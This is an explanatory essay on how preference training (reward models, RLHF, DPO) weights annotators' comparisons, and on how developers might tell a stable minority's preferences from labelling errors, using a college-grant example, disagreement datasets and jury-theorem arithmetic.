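# Minority preferences and adaptive weighting when annotators disagree systematically

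## How models are trained on people's comparisons

Preference optimisation is a stage in training a language model. A developer takes two outputs for the same prompt, asks a person, called an annotator, which is better, and adjusts the model so that outputs like the preferred one become more probable. By this stage the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and, usually, to imitate written demonstrations. The comparisons then shape how it behaves as an assistant, including how much it explains, what it refuses, and which facts it mentions or omits.

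Annotators often disagree, sometimes by accident and sometimes because of stable differences between people that would produce the same disagreement if they judged again. In this context, a minority is a smaller group of annotators, not necessarily a demographic one, whose judgements on some kind of question consistently oppose the majority's. Training combines everyone's labels into one model, so every label ends up with some weight, and several methods recompute the weights as training proceeds. Such weights are usually called "adaptive", but the methods have opposite aims. Some reduce the weight of labels that look unlikely, which could remove a minority's judgements as noise. Others increase the influence of the group that the model serves worst, which could preserve those judgements.

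### One preference pair

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical company whose chatbot helps high-school students with college admissions. The company asks its customers which replies they find helpful. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. After training on this feedback, the chatbot mentions the grant less often. Most users benefit slightly, but students who needed the grant to afford college lose a great deal.

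From here on, the grant example has one prompt, two replies and 100 annotators. A student asks how to prepare for college. Reply A gives general advice and omits the grant. Reply B leaves out a little of that advice to make room for the grant. Eighty annotators find A slightly better. The other twenty, who come from low-income families, prefer B, and the difference matters greatly to them.

A preference pair records which of two outputs for the same prompt an annotator preferred. It is stored as the prompt $x$, the preferred output $y_w$ (the "winner") and the rejected output $y_l$ (the "loser"). In the grant example, A is the winner in eighty records and B in twenty.

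Developers often collect several pairs at once by asking people to rank a set of outputs. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI's researchers did this for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. Contractors first wrote demonstrations for the model to imitate. They then ranked four to nine outputs per prompt, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. The researchers fitted a scoring model to the rankings and trained the language model to earn high scores.

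### The reward model

That scoring model is the reward model, a function $r(x,y)$ that gives each output a single number. To fit it, developers need a formula that links scores to choices, and the common one is the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The probability that an annotator prefers A to B depends only on how far A's score exceeds B's. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. A lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

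The reward model's loss, the quantity that training reduces, is the average of a penalty over all $N$ labels:

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{w,i}) - r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big)$$

The penalty for each label is minus the logarithm of the probability that the current scores assign to the annotator's choice. If A's current score is 1 higher than B's, a label for A adds a penalty of 0.31 and a label for B adds 1.31. Each training step changes the model's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the average penalty.

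The formula assumes that one underlying score explains everyone's choices and that departures from it are random. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of preference-training methods, lists differences between annotators among the ways real data violate this assumption.

### The policy, the reference model and beta

The model being trained is the policy, written $\pi$. It is a probability distribution over outputs: $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model answers prompt $x$ with output $y$. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same model before preference training. The standard objective rewards the policy for high scores and penalises it for leaving the reference model:

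$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's outputs. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much two distributions differ. Here it is the average, over the policy's outputs, of the logarithm of the factor by which each output's probability has changed since preference training began. It is zero if nothing has changed. Beta sets the strength of the penalty.

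*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for outputs like those the annotators saw, so a policy that moves far from those outputs can get high scores for bad text. The penalty also keeps answers varied, because without it the policy could collapse onto a few high-scoring ones.

The best policy under this objective has an exact form:

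$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

$Z(x)$ is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the reference model produces two replies, A and B, equally often, and A's score is higher by 1. With beta at 1, the trained policy produces A about 2.7 times as often as B. With the same labels and scores but beta at 0.1, the ratio is $e^{10}$, about 22,000. A smaller beta moves the policy further towards the preferred output, so even a modest lead in score can make the policy produce that output almost every time.

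### Direct preference optimisation

OpenAI trained InstructGPT towards this objective with reinforcement learning. The policy produced answers, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm raised the probability of those that scored well. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Rafailov and colleagues developed direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the separate reward model.

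They start from the exact form above and solve it for the score:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\Big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\Big]$$

So a policy already implies a score for every output, which depends on how much more probable the output has become relative to the reference model. $Z(x)$ is impractical to compute, since it is a sum over every possible output. But Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, and there $Z(x)$ cancels. If one puts the implied scores into the reward model's loss, the result is a loss on the policy itself:

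$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma(m_i), \qquad m_i = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{w,i} \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{w,i} \mid x_i)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{l,i} \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{l,i} \mid x_i)}$$

The margin $m_i$ is positive if training has favoured the winner over the loser, relative to the reference model, and negative if it has favoured the loser.

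DPO already gives labels unequal weights, which change during training. In a training step, label $i$ moves the policy towards its winner with a weight proportional to $\sigma(-m_i)$, where $m_i$ is the label's margin. At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so every margin is zero and every label has weight one half. Later, labels that the policy satisfies by a wide margin have almost no weight, and labels that it contradicts have more. Rafailov and colleagues report that a simpler version without this weighting can make the model's output degenerate. The weighting follows from the shape of the loss, though, and nobody chose it with minorities in mind. The reward model's loss has the same shape, so it weights labels in the same way.

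### What developers usually discard

Neither loss includes the annotator's identity. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for such information, and for anything else that affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model. They write the value of output $a$ to an annotator, called the annotator's utility, as $u(a,z)$, where $z$ is the hidden context. In the grant example, $z$ is family income. The training data show only an average over $z$, with 80% of labels favouring A. One hundred like-minded annotators who each chose A 80% of the time would produce the same figure.

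Developers often don't report who their annotators are, even when they know. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) surveys 95 papers on human feedback, 50 of which used it to steer large language models. Most relied on fewer than 100 people. In one dataset, 20 people supplied 80% of the feedback, and in another, five people supplied half. Only nine of the 50 papers documented their workforce well. Kirk and colleagues recommend attaching a pseudonymous annotator ID to every item of feedback, which would at least let later researchers check whether the same people keep dissenting.

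The way annotators are selected can reduce disagreement before data collection begins. OpenAI wanted InstructGPT contractors who could recognise sensitive prompts and harmful outputs, so it chose about 40 people partly by how often they agreed with its researchers on a labelling task. But such a test can also exclude competent annotators who judge sensitive prompts differently.

A label also doesn't record how strongly the annotator preferred the winning output. An annotator who can afford college only with the grant contributes one label, just like one who mildly prefers shorter answers. A wide gap between two scores in a Bradley-Terry model therefore means that the labels are lopsided, but it doesn't measure how much the choice mattered to anyone. Some datasets do record strength of preference, but the standard loss has no term for it. In MultiPref, for example, which holds about 10,000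 preference pairs, annotators marked their choice as slightly or significantly better.

Comparison data often doesn't record disagreement between annotators. Most InstructGPT comparisons were labeled by only one contractor to save money, although the contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) had already acknowledged that its comparisons lacked an unambiguous right answer, especially when the outputs were similar.

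When several people judge the same pair, the standard practice is to keep only the majority's choice. For *Diverging Preferences* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues obtained the individual labels behind two such datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They counted a pair as divergent if annotators disagreed about the winner and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By that definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref diverged, as did 24% of the roughly 12,000 pairs in HelpSteer2. The original public release of HelpSteer2 had left out the samples with high disagreement.

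Zhang and colleagues then tested whether reward models' scores reflect disagreement among annotators. One model, trained on aggregated HelpSteer2 scores, scored the two outputs an average of 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed on the winner, 1.22 when they disagreed, and 1.34 when they held strong preferences in opposite directions. If the scores reflected disagreement, the last gap would have been much smaller. Training on every individual label, without a majority vote, did not fix this in their experiments.

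### The weighted loss

Most of these practices, and all the adaptive methods, fit one formula. Let $\ell_i(\theta)$ be the loss on label $i$ for a model with parameters $\theta$, and give the label a weight $w_i$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, \ell_i(\theta), \qquad w_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i = 1$$

With $\ell_i = -\log \sigma(m_i)$, this objective is weighted DPO. With score differences in place of $m_i$, it trains a reward model on weighted comparisons. Other functions of the margin also work, and Raheja and Pochhi show that several alternatives to DPO differ from it mainly in that function. The weights can be chosen independently of the function.

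The default, $w_i = 1/N$, weights every label equally and so favours the majority. Majority voting sets the weight of every outvoted label to zero, so in the grant example it deletes all twenty labels for B. Filtering out disputed pairs sets the weights of both sides to zero. InstructGPT's loss also has unequal weights, because it divides by the number of pairs in each ranking. A pair from a ranking of nine therefore counts one sixth as much as a pair from a ranking of four. The InstructGPT paper also suggests that, for text that disproportionately affects a minority group, developers may want to give more weight to labels from annotators in that group. In the grant example, making the weight of each label for B four times as large would give the two groups equal totals.

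All of these weights stay fixed during training. An adaptive weight multiplies a label's or a group's share of the loss, and the training procedure recomputes the weight as the model changes. The loss already contains the factor $\sigma(-m_i)$, so the product of that factor and the adaptive weight determines how strongly a label pushes the model.

Suppose the policy has begun to favor A, so the twenty labels for B now have a high loss. Some methods treat high loss as a sign of error and lower the weights of these labels. Others raise the weights because they treat high average loss within a group as a sign that the model serves that group badly. Both approaches use the loss, but the second also needs to know which labels come from the same group, which most datasets don't record.

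### Disclosures by developers in 2025 and 2026

The large developers have recently published more about collecting opinions than about weighting them. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four responses to each of a set of contested prompts. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of a model that applied its Model Spec, the company's written statement of how its models should behave. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time. OpenAI focused on preferences that participants shared, used them to revise the Spec, and left disagreement among participants to future research.

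In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), also at OpenAI, returned to the same participants' data and published part of what the project had set aside. Participants had rated criteria for a good response from −10 to 10, so the ratings show how strongly they felt. Counting strength of feeling can reverse a majority result. If eighty people rated "mentions the grant" at −1 and twenty rated it at 10, the average would be 1.2, which favours the minority's reply. The full dataset keeps criteria that conflict. A shorter version keeps up to four highly rated and mutually compatible criteria per prompt, and Hitzig and colleagues say it "often reflects the biases of dominant perspectives" among the participants. They offer the dataset as a tool for research and diagnosis, and do not claim that OpenAI trains its models on it.

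Written principles and model-generated feedback now partly replace annotators' labels. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values that Anthropic intends for its model Claude. According to Anthropic, Claude uses the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses, so a model can now make comparisons that annotators once made. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as a target for training and evaluation, though not a complete account of the training stack. It also acknowledges that many questions of model behaviour have no single morally correct answer that everyone can agree on.

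When a rule or a model's ranking replaces human labels, disagreement is settled earlier, either by staff writing the rule or by the model applying it, so the data contains no 80-to-20 split to reweight. Outsiders can't easily judge how much this has displaced human comparisons. Anthropic's announcement gives no figure for the human labels that remain in Claude's training and doesn't explain how the company resolves conflicts among them.

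## Systematic disagreement and labelling error

In the grant example, the stored data doesn't show why twenty of the hundred labels favour reply B. Those annotators may want the grant mentioned, but they could just as well have preferred A and chosen B by mistake. Reducing the weight of their labels improves the model if the labels are mistakes, but removes a minority's view if they aren't.

### Two definitions

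The communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff distinguished systematic from random disagreement in *Systematic and Random Disagreement and the Reliability of Nominal Data* (2008). *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) summarises a later version of his argument, in which random variation is an unavoidable by-product of human coding, while systematic disagreement reflects features of the data or the annotators.

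Krippendorff regarded both systematic disagreement and labelling error as threats to reliability, because his field needs coders who can replace one another. In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a guide for users of a text-analysis program, he lists "uncommon prejudices" among the irrelevant influences that coding instructions should withstand. Developers who train on preferences, by contrast, collect labels to learn what people want, so a stable difference between annotators is part of what they set out to measure.

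The definitions of labelling error and systematic disagreement used here depend on each annotator's own judgement. Let $s_{ij}$ be the reply that annotator $j$ would choose on pair $i$ after attentive reconsideration, and let $y_{ij}$ be the reply they actually chose. A label is an error if $y_{ij} \neq s_{ij}$, which means that the annotator would withdraw it. Two annotators disagree systematically on a kind of question if their considered choices $s$ differ on pairs of that kind and would differ again if they judged again. The flip rate $e$ is the share of labels that error has reversed.

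Neither definition mentions the majority. A low-income annotator who means to choose B but clicks A makes a labelling error, and the error adds a label to the majority's side. The definitions also don't specify whether a considered choice is correct.

Ambiguity is a property of the item. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One reply describes the server in the first person, and the other imitates its command line. Two annotators with identical tastes could choose different replies because they read the request differently. Their disagreement looks random if each settles on a reading by chance, but it recurs and counts as systematic if their backgrounds consistently lead them to different readings.

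An indifferent annotator has no considered choice. When the interface forces a choice, the label doesn't record a preference, but it isn't an error either, because the annotator has no reason to withdraw it.

### Why one label per pair cannot settle the cause

Suppose a developer has many pairs like the one in the grant example. Each pair has a single anonymous label from a new annotator, and 20% of the labels favour B. Perhaps 20% of annotators always prefer B and nobody makes mistakes. Or perhaps everyone prefers A, but annotators pick the wrong reply 20% of the time. In both cases, each label is an independent draw with a 20% chance of favouring B, so any dataset collected this way is equally likely under either explanation. More labels would make the estimate of 20% more precise but would not help the developer tell which explanation is correct.

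Mixtures fit as well. If a share $p$ of annotators prefers B and the flip rate is $e$, the share of labels that dissent is

$$d = p(1-e) + (1-p)e$$

The first term counts minority members who label as they intend, and the second counts majority members who make an error. The equation has two unknowns, the minority's size and the flip rate, so different combinations can give the same $d$. For example, $d$ is 20% with a 20% minority and no errors, with no minority and a 20% flip rate, or with a 10% minority and a 12.5% flip rate.

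If every pair had the same flip rate, the developer could use other pairs to check whether 20% is too high. Suppose only 3% of labels dissent on pairs where one reply contains an obvious arithmetic mistake. The common flip rate could then be at most 3%, so at least 18% of annotators would have to prefer B on the grant pairs. But flip rates probably vary between items, because people slip more often when replies are long, similar or technical. If each item can have its own flip rate, errors alone can reproduce any pattern of dissent below 50%. To rule out errors as the whole explanation, the developer must either assume something about how they arise or collect different data.

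### What a second judgement reveals

Now suppose each annotator judges two pairs that raise the same question. In the second pair, a student asks how to pay for college, and again only one reply mentions the grant. If a stable group of 20% prefers the grant replies, about 20% of annotators will dissent on both pairs. If the dissent comes from independent errors, only $0.2 \times 0.2 = 4\%$ will dissent on both. In every row of the table below, 20% of annotators dissent on each pair taken alone.

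| Cause of the dissent | Dissent on both pairs | Dissent on one pair | Dissent on neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable 20% minority, no errors | 20% | 0% | 80% |
| No minority, 20% flip rate | 4% | 32% | 64% |
| Stable 10% minority, 12.5% flip rate | 9% | 22% | 69% |
| No minority, no errors, 40% of annotators indifferent and choosing at random | 10% | 20% | 70% |

With 100 annotators, about twenty would dissent twice if the minority is real and about four if it isn't, and chance alone would almost never produce twenty. With ten annotators, about two would dissent twice if the minority is real and most often none if it isn't, so a small panel provides much weaker evidence.

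The share of annotators who dissent on only one of the two pairs gives the second equation needed to separate labelling error from minority preference. If both pairs raise exactly the same question and nobody is indifferent, dissenting on just one pair requires exactly one error, which happens with probability $2e(1-e)$. If 22% of annotators do this, the flip rate $e$ is about 12.5%, and the equation for $d$ then gives a minority of about 10%.

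However, the two bottom rows are nearly the same, even though nobody prefers B in the last one. A developer can distinguish them by offering annotators a tie option, asking how strong each preference is, or collecting more judgements. Over ten related pairs, a minority member with a flip rate of 12.5% would dissent about nine times, while an indifferent annotator would dissent about five times.

The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, but some aren't. An annotator who always clicks the reply on the left will dissent on both pairs if the grant reply is on the left both times, so the developer should randomise the order. An annotator who has misunderstood the instructions may dissent on every pair, then withdraw the labels after learning of the mistake. Repeated dissent therefore shows that an annotator is consistent, but not that they would stand by the labels.

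The choice of the second pair also matters. If the grant reply is the shorter one in both pairs, people who dissent twice may just prefer short replies. Repeating the first pair exactly avoids this problem, but annotators may remember their earlier answer and copy it.

### The data this requires

This check requires an identifier that links each annotator's labels, and each annotator must judge repeated or related pairs. A developer can detect a stable minority without demographic information, although that information may help explain who belongs to it.

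The usual agreement statistics don't help much in separating labelling error from systematic disagreement. Krippendorff distinguishes stability, which is a coder's agreement with their own earlier judgements, from replicability, which is agreement between different coders who follow the same instructions. He recommends replicability as the standard measure and notes that it captures inconsistency both within and between coders. Zhang and colleagues report agreement of 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Frequent slips or strong differences in taste could produce either figure.

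Many preference datasets lack the necessary links. InstructGPT's dataset had only one label for most comparisons. When developers collect several, *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) puts the usual number at three to five per item. About half of randomly drawn three-person panels would include nobody from a 20% minority. Publishers may also leave out the individual labels, as in the first releases of MultiPref and HelpSteer2.

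Privacy is another obstacle. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein warn in *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) that tracking individual annotators can be intrusive on sensitive tasks, and that a detailed enough profile can identify them. People who face persecution may have good reason not to identify themselves.

### Predicting labels from the annotator

Much of the evidence for systematic disagreement comes from work on hate speech and offensive comments. That work used language models that are now several generations old, so its accuracy results are outdated, but the reasoning behind the experiments still holds. If annotators differed only through independent mistakes, knowing who gave a label wouldn't help predict it.

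Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues compared ways of predicting the majority label on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. Eighteen annotators had marked whether posts contained hate speech, with about three labels per post and an average of 4,800 labels per annotator. The researchers trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, with shared lower layers and a separate final layer for each annotator, then took a majority vote over the eighteen predictions. This model scored 59.5 at predicting the real majority label, measured by F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100. A model trained directly on majority labels scored 57.3. Eighteen entirely separate models scored only 53.5, probably because some annotators had supplied too little data.

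They suggest that majority voting had itself added noise. Different annotators judged different posts, so two posts containing the same phrase could receive opposite labels depending on who sat on each panel. If three of the hundred annotators in the grant example are drawn at random to vote on each of many such pairs, the minority preference will win on about 10% of the pairs. The aggregated labels will then look as if about 10% of them had been flipped, even though no annotator made a mistake.

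The improvement on Gab was small, and results on other data were mixed. On six emotion-labelling tasks with 82 annotators, the same method did better than the majority-label model on two and worse on four. After the researchers removed annotators with fewer than 1,000 labels, it did better on four and worse on two, though the ranges largely overlapped. A separate layer can also improve predictions just by learning that one annotator is stricter than another, which is a stable difference between people but a much simpler one than a minority view on a particular question.

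Fleisig and colleagues tested whether a model could predict how members of a targeted group would rate text that might offend them. In their data, five people rated each comment from 0 (not at all offensive) to 4 (very offensive), and each annotator rated about twenty comments. A model given only the comment mispredicted individual ratings by 0.88 points on average. When the model was also given the annotator's demographics and survey answers about online experiences, the error fell to 0.69. The error in predicting the average rating among annotators who belonged to the targeted group fell from 0.76 to 0.59.

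Random slips can't explain that improvement, but the model could have learned the habits of individuals instead of views that a group shares. Fewer than 9% of the profiles fitted more than one annotator, so a full profile usually identified a single person. A simpler version of the model received only the annotator's race, the kinds of social media they used, and whether they considered toxic posts a problem. On average, 31 annotators shared each combination of these answers, and the error was still only 0.79. So about half of the improvement remained when the model could no longer easily identify individuals.

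Bare identifiers, by contrast, raised the error slightly, to 0.92. Fleisig and colleagues suspect that their model made poor use of these arbitrary codes, and they cite another team that achieved an error of 0.61 on the same data with identifiers and demographics. When annotator identity doesn't improve predictions in an experiment, the reason may therefore lie more in the model than in the annotators.

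The same caution applies to *Unifying Data Perspectivism and Personalization* (Plepi, Neuendorf and colleagues, 2022), which analysed 210,000 verdicts by 13,000 users of a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. A model given the situation and the judge's identifier predicted 85.1% of verdicts correctly. Accuracy was still 84.3% for judges not seen in training, so the identifier had contributed little. For unseen situations, accuracy fell to 66.7%. About 71% of all verdicts cleared the poster, so always guessing that outcome would have done at least as well. Methods that used a judge's other comments did only slightly better overall. Most judges had given few verdicts, about sixteen each on average, so there may have been stable differences between them that the models couldn't learn. But in this dataset, the situation explained far more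 of the variation than the available information about the judge.

### Evidence from preference pairs and chatbot ratings

The most direct evidence on comparisons of chatbot replies is Zhang and colleagues' analysis of why annotators diverged. They developed a list of ten causes from 100 divergent pairs in each of two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and three of them independently classified 50 more from each. Agreement among the three was moderate, at 0.59 and 0.58 on a scale like the one above. A pair could have several causes. They identified length most often, in 38% of divergent pairs in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. They identified formatting in 20% and 32%, and unclear requests in 20% and 22%. In 20% of the MultiPref pairs, both replies refused the request but in different ways. They conclude that personal preference explains most disagreement, with factors such as length, complexity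 or an unclear prompt influencing over 75% of cases.

Annotators held strong preferences in opposite directions in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, so indifference can't account for all of the disagreement.

The evidence that such preferences are stable is weaker. Zhang and colleagues inferred the causes of disagreement by reading the replies and didn't ask annotators to judge the pairs again. If one reply is long and the other short, length is a natural explanation even if the dissenting annotator doesn't consistently prefer short replies. Unclear requests produce systematic disagreement only if the same people keep reading them the same way. Some divergence also reflects flaws in the replies, such as false statements, which they identified in 14% of divergent pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. An annotator who overlooked a false statement might well withdraw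 the label after learning of it.

They also trained a reward model to predict the spread of annotators' scores for a reply, and used it to identify pairs on which people strongly disagreed. On HelpSteer2 it scored 0.65 on a measure where guessing gives 0.5, while ordinary reward models scored just below 0.5. Disagreement is partly predictable from the text, which counts against a uniform rate of flipped labels. But disagreement would also be predictable if that rate varied with the item.

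Two datasets provide more of the links between labels that the repeated-judgement check needs. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries and recorded their 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Every rating is linked to a pseudonymous identifier and a detailed profile of the participant. Most participants completed six conversations, including some about their values and some about controversial topics, so researchers can follow one person across several related judgements. In a survey beforehand, participants rated the importance of various model qualities from 0 to 100. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89, with little spread. Alignment with the participant's own values averaged 54, with answers spread widely across the scale.

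PRISM is limited for this purpose because participants wrote their own prompts. Two people's ratings may differ because they were usually rating replies to different questions. Kirk and colleagues also found only weak correlations between what participants said they valued and how they later judged replies. This could reflect the particular conversations or the design of the task, but it means a profile of stated values is a poor substitute for repeated judgements from the same person.

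For the smaller part of the DICES dataset, Aroyo and colleagues had 123 US annotators judge the safety of the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. They recruited for balance across age and ethnic groups and gave every annotator an identifier, so researchers can see whether the people who dissent on one conversation about race also dissent on the next. *GRASP* (2023), a framework for measuring how closely group membership goes with a shared perspective, uses DICES and one other dataset because both have full sets of repeated labels along with demographics.

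Aroyo and colleagues' comparison shows that how cohesive a group appears depends on the statistic. Latine annotators agreed with one another significantly more than other ethnic groups did on a standard measure of reliability, but white annotators agreed most and multiracial annotators least when agreement was measured as the share who chose the most popular answer. Neither statistic shows directly that one group's judgements oppose another's. The multiracial group also had only thirteen members.

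### Careless annotators

DICES also provides clear evidence of carelessness. Aroyo and colleagues excluded 19 of the 123 annotators (15%) from the smaller part of the dataset for low-quality work. Some had finished suspiciously fast, and others had given every conversation the same label. In the larger part, they excluded 13 of 173.

Fifteen per cent is close to the size of the minority in the grant example. Someone who marks all 350 conversations as unsafe is also perfectly consistent and would dissent repeatedly, so a check for repeated dissent alone would count that person as a member of a stable minority. The problem is clear here from the content of the conversations, because experts had rated more than 40% of them as benign and an attentive reader would be unlikely to find every one unsafe. It is therefore useful to include some items on which attentive people agree, in addition to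 collecting repeated judgements.

Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, reject the view that every response to a subjective task is equally valid. Annotators get tired, lose concentration and misread guidelines even when the question is about values. To reduce such errors, Kraus and Kroll recommend short tasks, practice rounds and pilot studies in which researchers investigate the cause of each disagreement.

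Measures that reduce labelling error can also suppress real disagreement. Kraus and Kroll retell how researchers at UCLA sorted television programmes by type of violence and worked hard to make their coders agree. The coders did agree, but they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as an action series about a Texas Ranger, a grouping few viewers would have agreed with. High agreement can mean that annotators are applying the researchers' rules instead of their own judgement.

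### Recent methods

Researchers still lack a standard way to separate systematic disagreement from labelling error during training. Cui, Huang and Abeynayake (2026), in *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision*, say that existing methods which train on the spread of annotators' labels have no explicit mechanism for distinguishing systematic subjectivity from annotation noise. Their method combines the predictions of several models and adds a term to the loss that either encourages or discourages differences between those predictions. They choose between the two by testing which scores better on held-out data, and the method does not check whether any annotator's dissent would recur.

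Two of the four datasets they used would allow such a check. In each, the same annotators labelled every post, so a researcher could look for a person who keeps dissenting on the same kind of question. But one had three annotators and the other had six, which is too few to estimate how common a minority view is.

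## When a dissenting judgement is mistaken and when it is only different

The twenty annotators in the grant example may sincerely and consistently prefer reply B and still be wrong that it is better. Someone who wants to treat their labels as noise could therefore concede that nobody clicked the wrong button, but argue that eighty people are more likely to be right than twenty.

### The case for trusting the majority

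That argument needs three premises:

1. Correctness: one of the two replies really is better.
2. Competence: each annotator is more likely than not to choose it, and all of them are equally likely to do so.
3. Independence: one annotator's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

If all three hold, the majority is a better guide than any single annotator, and the outvoted labels are probably mistakes. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, worked out the mathematics in 1785. Suppose an odd number $n$ of annotators each have probability $p$ of being right. The probability that the majority is right is

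$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Siscoe (2022), in *Marquis de Condorcet's Jury Theorem and Democracy*, considers a jury of three whose members are each right 60% of the time. There are three ways for exactly two of them to be right, each with a probability of 14.4%, and the probability that all three are right is 21.6%. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. With 25 jurors the figure is 84.6%, and with 101 it is about 98%. As the jury grows, the share of correct votes settles near 60%, so it rarely falls below half.

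On these premises, an 80-20 split is very strong evidence. If each annotator is right 60% of the time and both replies were equally likely to be better beforehand, the odds that A is better are $1.5^{60}$ to one, or about 37 billion to one. But a hundred such annotators would usually split about 60 to 40, and 80 or more of them would choose the better reply in fewer than one in 10,000 panels. A developer who often sees 80-20 splits should conclude that the annotators are more competent than this, or that the premises don't describe them.

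### What happens without each premise

The theorem requires a correct answer that doesn't depend on the vote. In their handbook chapter *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann call this the main metaphysical assumption behind such results. Developers who define the correct label as whatever most annotators chose can't use the theorem to defend majority voting, because their definition makes the majority right however careless its members were.

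A question may also have a correct answer for each person but no single answer for everyone. Reply A could serve a high-income student better, and reply B a low-income one. If annotators judge which reply is better for themselves, a majority vote tends to pick the reply that is better for most of them. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) notes that how much each person gains or loses might also matter. In the grant example, that could make B the better reply overall.

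When each annotator is right less than half the time, the theorem works in reverse. If each of 101 annotators is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time, and a larger panel does even worse.

The theorem can also fail when annotators differ in competence, even if each is right more than half the time. If three annotators make independent errors and are right 95%, 60% and 60% of the time, their majority is right only about 82% of the time, so the best of them would do better alone. In such cases, simple majority voting may not be the best rule. If errors are independent and neither reply is more likely to be better at the outset, the best rule gives annotator $j$, who is right with probability $p_j$, the weight

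$$w_j = \log\frac{p_j}{1-p_j}$$

An annotator who is right 95% of the time then counts about seven times as much as one who is right 60% of the time. Someone who is right half the time has no weight. Someone who is right less often than that has negative weight, so their label counts as evidence for the other reply. The weights depend on each annotator's reliability, and an annotator doesn't lose weight just for being outvoted.

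Annotators' errors may not be independent even if they never speak to one another, because they may have read the same misleading article or learned the same concepts at school. Suppose the shared evidence is helpful on 75% of pairs, where each annotator is right 70% of the time, and misleading on the rest, where each is right 30% of the time. Each annotator's average accuracy is still 60%, but the majority of a panel of 101 is now right on only about 75% of pairs. A panel of a million would do no better, because the majority is almost always wrong on the misleading pairs.

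### Taste, expertise and experience

Suppose twenty annotators prefer short replies and eighty prefer long ones that contain the same information. It is doubtful that either preference is the correct one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on jury theorems suggests that judgements of taste may express desires, or beliefs that no fact makes correct. The vote shows how many people prefer short replies, but it gives no reason to think they are mistaken.

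Whether a dissenting judgement is mistaken can depend on the developer's instructions. If the developer asks which reply most users would prefer, there is a correct answer, and annotators who follow their own taste may get it wrong. If the developer only asks which reply is "better", some annotators will report their own taste and others will predict what users want, so part of their disagreement will come from interpreting the question differently.

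A question about combining two medicines has a correct answer. Suppose 101 annotators compare two replies to it, and five of them are pharmacists who are each right 95% of the time. The other 96 share a popular misconception and are each right only 40% of the time. If the annotators' errors are otherwise independent, the majority of the full panel is right about 6% of the time and the majority of the pharmacists 99.9% of the time, so majority voting would usually discard the most reliable labels.

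To avoid this, the developer has to recognise experts without being an expert. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) lists five kinds of evidence that the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed for such situations: the arguments that rival experts give, whether other experts agree, credentials and similar appraisals, interests and biases, and track records. A preference pair contains none of this evidence, but the developer could record annotators' credentials and test the annotators on questions with known answers.

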